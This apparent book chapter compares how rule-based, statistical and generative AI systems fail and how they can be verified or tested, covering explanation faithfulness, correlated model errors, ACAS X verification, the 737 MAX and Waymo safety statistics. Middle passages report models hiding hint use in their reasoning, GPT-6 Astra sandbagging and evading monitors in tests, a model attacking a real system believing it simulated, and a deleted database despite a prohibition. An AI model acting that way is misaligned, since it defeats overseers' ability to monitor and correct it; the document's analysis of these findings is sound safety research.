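A failure is silent if the wrong output looks like a right one. A rule engine fails openly when no rule matches the case and it returns nothing. It fails silently when a rule matches but is wrong for the case, as with MYCIN's advice on cholera. A statistical model nearly always returns a score, because it can compute one from almost any set of numbers. A generative model returns a fluent answer even when it is wrong. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that plausible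 errors deserve more attention than shocking ones, because organisations get used to them before anyone recognises a hazard.

Developers can add a detector for unfamiliar input. The simplest raises an alarm when a classifier's highest probability is low, a method Hendrycks and Gimpel tested in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2017). It misses strange inputs that produce extreme scores, like the temperature typed as 384. Another type estimates how probable the input itself is. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained such estimators on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The estimators then assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs, probably because the house numbers vary less from pixel to pixel.

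Detectors work much better on obviously strange inputs than on nearly familiar ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared many methods on classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. One of the best had an AUROC of about 0.96 for clearly different pictures, such as close-ups of textures, but only about 0.78 for objects resembling the known classes. Many unfamiliar hospital cases are of this harder type, such as an unusual form of a common disease. A detector that examines only the inputs would also have missed the change in April 2020, when a familiar fever came to have a different likely cause.

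*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tests a detector that samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Its average AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones was about 0.79. Like any consistency check, it misses errors that the model repeats.

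### People as the last check

If no detector raises an alarm, the person reading the output has to notice the error. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, makes the reader less likely to do so.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured the effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had made 12 of these suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

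Users could be more careful if they knew which questions a system was likely to get wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people an answer to one question and asked whether the same respondent would get a different question right, collecting nearly 19,000 judgments across 79 tasks. A person who can solve a hard physics problem is probably good at arithmetic, but the same isn't reliably true of a language model. When mistakes had serious consequences, GPT-4 could do worse than smaller models on the questions people chose to give it, because its good answers to other questions had made those people overconfident. This is less of a problem with a sepsis score, because it performs only one task.

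Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the gap that develops when people rely on a system more than its record justifies. They offer no new data. Suppose, for example, that a tool makes one serious error per 1,000 uses and a doctor uses it five times a day. She will encounter about one such error every 200 working days, and the other 999 results will give her reason to stop checking.

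### The same request, a different answer

Engineers usually start investigating a failure by reproducing it. A rule engine or a fitted statistical model normally gives the same output for the same input until somebody changes the software, but a language model may give different outputs even when the software hasn't changed.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested this by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B. The responses included 80 different texts. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

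The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back to 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

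These differences are tiny, so at temperature zero they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. But the rest of the text then builds on whichever token is chosen. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation was negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The token probabilities in a borderline decision about antibiotics could easily fall in that range.

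Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest rewritten version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in another program for running models. A hospital that runs its own model can therefore get repeatable answers, while a customer of an online service depends on the provider for them. Repeatability helps an investigator but does not make the answers more accurate, and rewording the request can still change them.

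### Tracing an answer to its cause

MYCIN could display its steps. When it requested a laboratory result, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was applying. Typing WHY again showed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion. After MYCIN reached a conclusion, typing HOW listed the rules and facts behind it. These explanations matched MYCIN's reasoning because the program retrieved the rules it had used.

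The explanations did not include the reasons for the rules. In 1983, William Clancey, who worked on the project, discussed a rule that withheld tetracycline from children under eight. The drug can permanently stain growing teeth, but the program did not contain that reason. A doctor who knows it can decide that a life-threatening infection justifies an exception.

A person can read the weights of a small statistical model, but larger models need after-the-fact explanations. One method, LIME, fits a simple model to the large model's predictions for cases similar to the one being explained. Another, SHAP, divides the prediction among the input features by averaging how much each feature changes the prediction over every order in which the features could be added.

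Suppose a model gives a risk of 10% with neither fever nor a raised blood marker, 20% with fever alone, 30% with the marker alone and 60% with both. Fever adds 10 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added after the marker, so its share is the average, 20 points. The marker adds 20 points if it is added first and 40 if it is added after fever, so its share is 30. The two shares add up to the whole rise from 10% to 60%.

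Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, note that methods such as SHAP show which inputs influenced a prediction but not what association the model learned. SHAP could show that asthma lowered a patient's estimated risk, but not that better treatment was the reason. Explanations of image models can be worse. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the prediction. When they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, some methods still highlighted almost the same parts.

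### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary language. Many also write out their reasoning before answering, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes a condition for faithfulness, under which a step was irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged.

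Afolabi and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. They added a hint for a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", and the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while the other models' explanations almost never did. A doctor reading an explanation that left out the hint could find a medical argument for the wrong answer but no sign of the hint that caused it.

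The researchers also had each model list up to five reasoning steps and quote the words in the question that each step relied on. They then blanked out those words, one step at a time, and the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. This is weaker evidence than the hint experiment. An exam question often contains several findings that point to the same disease, so removing one would not change a good doctor's diagnosis either.

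The paper also reports that these removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but it compares rates from groups of very different sizes. GPT-5 initially got 92 questions right and only 8 wrong, and its average accuracy fell slightly after the removals. The study is small, but *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls it the closest existing attempt to fill the gap in testing the faithfulness of clinical reasoning.

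In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in medical questions. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", the reasoning of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was still about the acute form. Across the models whose reasoning was visible, 73% of such edits did not appear in the reasoning and did not change the answer.

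Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two physicians found the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed. Omitting an irrelevant detail from the reasoning may also be reasonable. Accuracy hardly changed when Xu and colleagues corrupted the written reasoning or didn't ask for any, which is more telling. Most of these models were small, so the result may not hold for the leading ones.

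Results for models trained to reason are mixed. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that these models mentioned misleading cues more often than ordinary models did. But *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints it had used in only 39% of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites other work in which models that appeared faithful were still hard to monitor because they left key factors out of their reasoning. The size of this problem varied sharply between model families.

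*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" in models' written reasoning. The planted text often changed the answer, so written reasoning can affect the answer a model gives. But DeepSeek-R1 disclosed that effect in only 5% of cases when the planted text was extreme and 35% when it was plausible.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Mentioning the hint does not prove that it affected the answer either, because a model may bring it up only while checking its answer. This is a fair criticism of tests that search for certain words, although the paper's experiments used only three small models. A suspicious passage in the reasoning is therefore worth investigating, but an explanation that looks sound is weak evidence that the model reached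 its answer that way.

Tools that examine a model's internal calculations have not solved the problem. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used them to predict the behaviour of Qwen3-8B, a small model, and none did better than predictions based on the transcript alone.

The leading models may also be getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that people and software are less able to detect misbehaviour from Astra's written reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors during sabotage tasks.

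The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the fall in monitorability "a substantial decrease". OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, monitors flagged Astra for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. The lower rate is reassuring only if the monitors still catch a similar share of the misbehaviour.

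Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers of the network several times, so more of the calculation can happen without writing text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might develop the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

### Repairing a fault without adding another

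Once engineers trace a fault in a rule-based system, they can edit the rule, although in a large system such as XCON the edit may disturb other rules. A statistical model is sometimes almost as easy to repair. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk.

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that low-risk patients could recover at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so they did better than other pneumonia patients. Sending them home because of this rule could have killed them. The researchers chose not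 to use the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern, and others that nobody had noticed.

Caruana and colleagues returned to these data, which covered about 14,000 patients, with a model of the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ)

Each *f*ⱼ is a curve showing how one input affects the risk, and each *f*ⱼₖ covers the joint effect of two inputs. A doctor can look at every curve. The model was about as accurate as less readable methods such as random forests, and its asthma term was visible. An engineer could then set that term to zero or raise it without changing the other terms. Doctors had to decide how high to raise it, because the data contained almost no asthmatic patients who had gone without the extra care.

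Deleting asthma from the data before training would have been less safe, because related inputs could have taken over part of its effect. The method also works only with inputs that mean something to a doctor. It wouldn't work for an X-ray, because nobody can review a separate curve for each of its 150,000 pixel values.

Other statistical models usually need retraining, which can change every weight. If retraining raises accuracy from 90% to 92%, the new model might correct some of the old errors and add no new ones. But the 8% of patients it misclassifies could also all be patients whom the old model classified correctly. Staff who had learned where the old model was unreliable would then be watching for the wrong mistakes.

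Updates to generative models can affect behaviour that the developers did not mean to change. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Under a well-known attack, the June version answered 31% of the harmful requests, down from 78% in March. But the share of its programming answers that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%, largely because it added formatting marks around the code. A person could delete the marks in seconds, but software that ran the answers directly would have stopped working.

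Some side effects are harder to notice. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that alignment training, which aims to make models safe and helpful, can also make them depart from a source text they are supposed to follow. On sources that conflicted with this training, 65% of a Claude Sonnet model's reasoning texts contained an argument that the source was misinformation before the output departed from it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without saying so. DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81% of cases, so the problem is not inevitable.

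The quickest way to repair a generative model is to add a line to its instructions, which requires no retraining. But a model does not always follow an explicit prohibition, as in the case of the deleted Replit database.

### Why a second model is a weak second opinion

Engineers often protect against failures with redundancy, for example by using the majority output of three components. If each component is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they all fail on the same cases, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

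Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. So although better models make fewer errors, using one to check another may catch a smaller share of them.

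Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a vote among models is worth. If *k* models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of effectively independent votes is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Nine independent models with the same error rates would together have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

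Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen. People's judgments were not fully independent either, but on the same measure they provided 4.0 to 5.8 votes in three versions of the test.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

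Matching the best model is a demanding standard for a vote, since a user may not know in advance which model is best. A vote can still do better than an average member. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mixed groups of models kept the correlation low enough for voting to be useful. Redundancy therefore has to be measured on the specific task.

Shared errors also affect conventional programs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-interception program, and the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using different models and three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a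 million test cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that could contain three points, but they calculated the circle passing through all three, which is larger when the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agent systems, although the programs written with OpenAI's Codex had no failures.

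Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so most of the improvement came from outvoting the bad one. Voting did not correct a geometry mistake when at least two programs in a group had made it.

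Shared errors can also leave someone without a second chance. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers' rankings were independent, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% got none. Similarly, a patient who takes the same symptoms to a second chatbot may get the same wrong answer.

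### The five properties compared

The table gives the usual behaviour of each kind, with the main exceptions in the last column.

| | Rule-based system | Statistical model | Generative model | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a failure | Visible if no rule matches, silent if a wrong rule does | Mostly silent, with a score for nearly any input | Mostly silent, with a plausible answer | Detectors catch many clearly strange inputs, and some language models abstain |
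| Repeating it | Same input, same output | Same input, same output until retraining | Output can vary even at temperature zero | Special server software makes a language model's output repeatable |
| Tracing it | Exact list of the rules used | Readable weights in small models, estimates in large ones | Written reasoning that may omit the real cause | A rule may not record its own reason, and some accurate statistical models are fully readable |
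| Repairing it | Edit the rule | Retrain, with possible new errors | Change the instructions or train further, with uncertain side effects | Edits can disturb other rules in a large system, and people can edit some statistical models directly |
| Sharing it | Every copy applies the same wrong rule | Copies share errors, and so can models trained on similar data | Models from different companies often make the same mistake | Local retraining can make copies differ, and some mixed groups of language models vote usefully |

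## What can be proved or tested before a system is used?

Before anyone relies on a system, engineers can prove that it meets its specification, or they can run it many times and count the failures.

### What a proof covers

In formal verification, engineers write a system's specification mathematically and prove that the system meets it for every input the specification covers, whereas testing checks only the inputs somebody tried.

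A proof shows only that a system meets its specification. For the hospital's neutropenia rule, engineers could prove that a program recommends antibiotics for every patient with fewer than 500 neutrophils per microlitre and a temperature of at least 38.3 °C. The program would still not recommend them for the girl with an infection who took paracetamol in the car and arrived at 37.9 °C. The proof would be correct, because the specification mentions temperature and not infection.

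### Three ways to avoid a collision

Engineers have built aircraft collision avoidance systems in three ways. These systems track nearby aircraft and, if one gets too close, tell the pilot how to avoid it. Their goal, to prevent near mid-air collisions, is unusually easy to state. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within both 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

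TCAS II, which large passenger aircraft must carry, uses hand-written logic. It estimates the time until the closest approach by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed. At cruising altitude, it issues an instruction when about 35 seconds remain. It compares the paths for climbing and descending, and further rules cover special cases. As with expert systems, some of the rules needed improvement. After a collision over Überlingen, Germany, killed 71 people in 2002, developers revised the rule for reversing an instruction when the other crew does not follow its own instruction.

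For ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, nobody wrote down when a pilot should climb. Engineers estimated how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn from one moment to the next. They also set a high cost for a near collision and a low cost for disturbing the pilot. A program then calculated the expected cost *J* of giving instruction *a* in situation *s*:

*J*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · min *J*(*s*′, *a*′)

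Here *c* is the immediate cost, the sum covers every situation *s*′ that might come next, and the last term is the cost of the best instruction *a*′ in that situation. Suppose a near collision costs 1,000 and an instruction costs 5. If an instruction would cut the risk from 0.4% to 0.1%, the expected cost is 4 for silence and 6 for the instruction, so the system stays silent. If it would cut the risk from 2% to 0.5%, the expected cost is 20 for silence and 10 for the instruction, so the pilot gets the instruction. The results go into a huge table, where the aircraft's computer looks them up in flight.

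ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also give instructions to turn. Its table took up 2 gigabytes, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the scores in less than 3 megabytes. The networks only approximate the table, so they can give different instructions.

### Fifteen billion counterexamples

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, analysed a development version of the ACAS X table together with its designers. Because two aircraft may already be too close to escape, they could not prove that near collisions never happen, so they worked out a safe region for each instruction, the positions and speeds from which a pilot who obeys it will stay clear of the other aircraft. They proved these regions correct with a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, and then compared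 them with the table at 648.6 billion points.

At 97.7% of the points, the table's instruction was safe or no instruction could have guaranteed safety. At the other 2.3%, about 15.2 billion points, a safer instruction was available. The 97.7% is not the share of encounters that end well, because it includes points where no instruction could have guaranteed safety and because the table has more points where the danger is greater.

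In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute while another, 1,200 feet above it, descends at the same rate. They will reach the same horizontal position in about 22 seconds. If neither pilot does anything, the first aircraft will pass about 1,000 feet above the second. But the table gives the first aircraft the instruction "do not climb". It levels off after rising another 155 feet, the second descends 1,110 feet, and they pass 67 feet apart. The designers traced this largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table and began to improve them.

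Many of the other counterexamples may be harmless, because ACAS X can correct an instruction a few seconds later and the analysis ignored such corrections. The analysis also generously assumed that the sensors were perfect, the other aircraft flew in a straight line, and the pilot obeyed within seconds. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, criticise the severe restrictions that earlier analyses placed on the other aircraft. They treat the encounter as a game in which the other pilot also makes decisions.

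### What Reluplex proved about the networks

Designers tested an earlier aircraft collision avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot cover every input to a neural network because there are infinitely many. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a way to prove statements about all of those inputs and applied it to the prototype ACAS Xu networks.

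Each network has 300 internal units that compute max(0, *x*), where *x* is a weighted sum of earlier values. A unit is "on" if *x* is positive and "off" otherwise. Once every unit is set to on or off, the network is a set of linear equations, and a standard method called simplex can check whether any input breaks the specification.

For example, a tiny network with two units might have the output max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*) and a specification that requires an output of at most 5 for any input between −3 and 4. If the first unit is on and the second off, the output equals *x*, which is at most 4. If the first is off and the second on, the output is negative. Otherwise *x* is 0, and so is the output. This proves that the network meets the specification for every input in that range.

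With 300 units, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off cases. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by allowing values that temporarily violate the max(0, *x*) rule and correcting them as it searches. It tries the on and off cases separately only for units whose values it has to correct repeatedly.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, each on between one and 45 networks.

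- Six held on every network they tested. Two of these concerned an intruder directly ahead, for which the networks should never output "clear of conflict".
- One held on 41 networks, and the search ran out of time on the other four. It took more than four days of computing.
- One, on a single network, ran out of time.
- One failed on the single network it applied to, where the output disagreed with the original table. The developers planned to retrain that network.
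- One failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable. In this case the specification had been too strict.

None of these proofs shows that an aircraft using the networks will avoid a collision. Each proof covers a single output, but an encounter involves a series of outputs, and the aircraft's movements affect the network's next input. Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, count about 50 safety properties that researchers have verified for ACAS Xu, but still list the cumulative effect of many decisions as a challenge.

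### How large a network can be verified in 2026?

The size limit depends on the type of network and on what people want to prove. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual contest, whose test problems still include the ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network in the contest is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

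A network can be entered in the contest even if little can be proved about it. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 colour values to change. Fewer than half of the teams voted to include VGG16 in the main track. The same was true of two vision transformers, which belong to the same family of networks as language models. These transformers have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, because their designers wanted to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. By comparison, the open-weight language model Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters.

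Most proofs about image networks also cover very little. They show that small changes to one picture won't change the label the network gives it, but they don't show that the label is right or cover any other picture.

Verification software can be wrong too. The contest gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Some cases are ambiguous because a proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. A network could meet its specification in exact arithmetic and narrowly violate it on a real machine.

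### Why text has no comparable specification

Faster computers may let researchers verify larger networks, but researchers would still need a precise requirement to prove. For collision avoidance, two distances define the requirement. A hospital might require that a discharge letter contain nothing false, omit nothing important and not mislead the patient's next doctor, but no one has a formula that decides, for every possible patient and letter, whether the letter meets these requirements. Medical knowledge changes, and competent doctors disagree about what is important.

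Engineers can specify parts of the task, for example by requiring every drug in the letter to appear in the patient's record and every dose to lie within a permitted range. A letter could pass both checks and still recommend the wrong drug.

Some generated output does have a full specification. For example, a plan for delivering packages by truck either works under the stated rules or does not, and the same can be true of a small computer program. In these cases, checking each output is usually easier than proving something about the model that produced it.

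### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even a precise specification for a simple program can leave out what matters most. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, a flight-control function built from conventional software with no AI. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too large, it moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

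The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 report on the first crash that the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. A sensor on the second aircraft also gave false readings, but Ethiopian and American investigators disagree about why.

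As far as these investigations show, MCAS did what its designers intended with the reading it received, so proving that the code matched its specification would not have revealed the problem. The specification did not require MCAS to compare the two sensors. Boeing later added that requirement.

Boeing had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and counter it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by triggering the movement without the false sensor reading that might cause it. In the real emergencies, the false reading also set off several warnings at once, and the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first.

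The Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors. Besides the software, they include a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the way the crew handled the emergency. But a safety analysis has to allow for poor maintenance and confused pilots, because both occur in service.

### What a clean test record shows

A realistic test can reveal mistakes that the people who wrote a specification did not think of. But a safety-critical system should fail very rarely, so a test has to be extremely long to provide much evidence of how often the system fails.

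If a system completes *N* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*N*. A system that fails in a share *p* of trials has a (1 − *p*)ᴺ chance of completing all *N* without a failure, and for small *p* this chance drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*N*. If a hospital tries a program on 300 patients and finds no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%.

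Aviation authorities generally want a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing takes about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. With 1,000 copies running day and night, it would still take 340 years. If one failure occurred, the test would have to run for about 4.7 billion hours in total. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method they examined could avoid the need for so much testing.

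Combining three separately written programs would greatly reduce the testing needed if they failed independently, but the programs in the missile-interception experiments did not. If each program failed once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, two would fail in the same hour only about three times in 10 billion hours (3 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵). Testing one program to confirm its failure rate would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years. Without assuming independence, engineers would again need 3 billion hours of testing to prove that joint failures occur less than once in a billion hours.

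In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest". For example, if an assessor begins by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and the system then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is only 50%.

The 3/*N* bound also requires that the trials resemble later use. If engineers change the software, earlier trials count only if someone can show that the change could not have caused new failures. Decades of safe flights by earlier 737s were no evidence that MCAS was safe. Earlier trials can also stop applying when the conditions of use change. Covid-19 made the sepsis alarm in Michigan less reliable, although its code stayed the same.

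### How many driverless miles are enough?

Driving illustrates the 3/*N* bound well because the failure rate of human drivers is known. Fortune (2016) gives 32,028 deaths on American roads in 2013 and about 3 trillion miles driven a year, or one death per 94 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive three times that distance, 281 million miles, without a death to show that it does no worse. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses slightly different figures and arrives at 275 million miles.

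Showing that the fleet is better than people takes much longer. Suppose it causes 20% fewer deaths. Over 5 billion miles, people would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. A difference of 11 is barely large enough to rule out luck at the 95% level, and the fleet would have only about an even chance of showing a difference that large. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need methods besides test driving.

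By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the 2016 estimate. That record includes at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report on the company's Phoenix service, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, fell into the road and was killed by another car, which drove away.

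Such a death is included in the bound for a fleet regardless of who was at fault, because the human average includes deaths on the same basis. With one death, the required distance rises from 281 million to about 444 million miles, so there is not yet enough data to tell whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers.

Less severe crashes are more common, and the evidence on them is much stronger. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on the same kinds of roads and adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most.

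| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing for chance, the true average could plausibly be as high as about 9, which would still be a reduction of roughly 85%. The row combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not settle the question about deaths either.

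These are the company's own figures, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to police. The difference in reportable crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which of the companies' crash reports an ordinary driver would have filed, and they counted only 22% of the reports.

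Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, and that the comparison therefore mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a good objection to the claim that the software drives better than an attentive person in a modern car. It matters less to pedestrians, who encounter old cars and distracted drivers too.

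The figures are evidence only that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average drivers on ordinary streets in these cities. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. The figures are not evidence about another company's cars or about winters in a city where Waymo has not driven. The miles are also not fully independent trials, because about 4,000 cars share the same software and a bad update could affect all of them on the same day.

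### Why benchmark scores are weaker evidence

When a driverless car is tested on the road, each mile is at least a sample of the real job, and a crash is easy to recognise. Benchmarks for generative models often lack both advantages. Their questions are rarely a random sample of what users will ask, and some may have appeared in the training data. People or other models have to decide which answers are wrong, and they can miss plausible errors.

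Many benchmarks are also small. One of the two task sets in Rabanser and colleagues' study of agent reliability had 26 tasks. An agent that completed all 26 correctly could still have a failure rate of 11%, even if the tasks were a random sample of its future work.

The bound also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. Rewording a request can change a model's answer, and an attacker can search for wording that makes the model fail instead of choosing it at random. A model may also act differently if it believes it is being tested. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, a model attacked a real system after concluding that it was in a simulation.

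A hospital can get better evidence by testing a model on the hospital's own work. Suppose a model drafts discharge letters for a random sample of 1,000 of the hospital's patients, and doctors check every letter against the record and find no dangerous errors. The upper bound on the rate of dangerous letters would be 0.3%. At 50,000 letters a year, that could still mean up to 150 dangerous letters, and the hospital would have to repeat the test whenever the provider replaced the model.

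## Does combining the three kinds remove their weaknesses?

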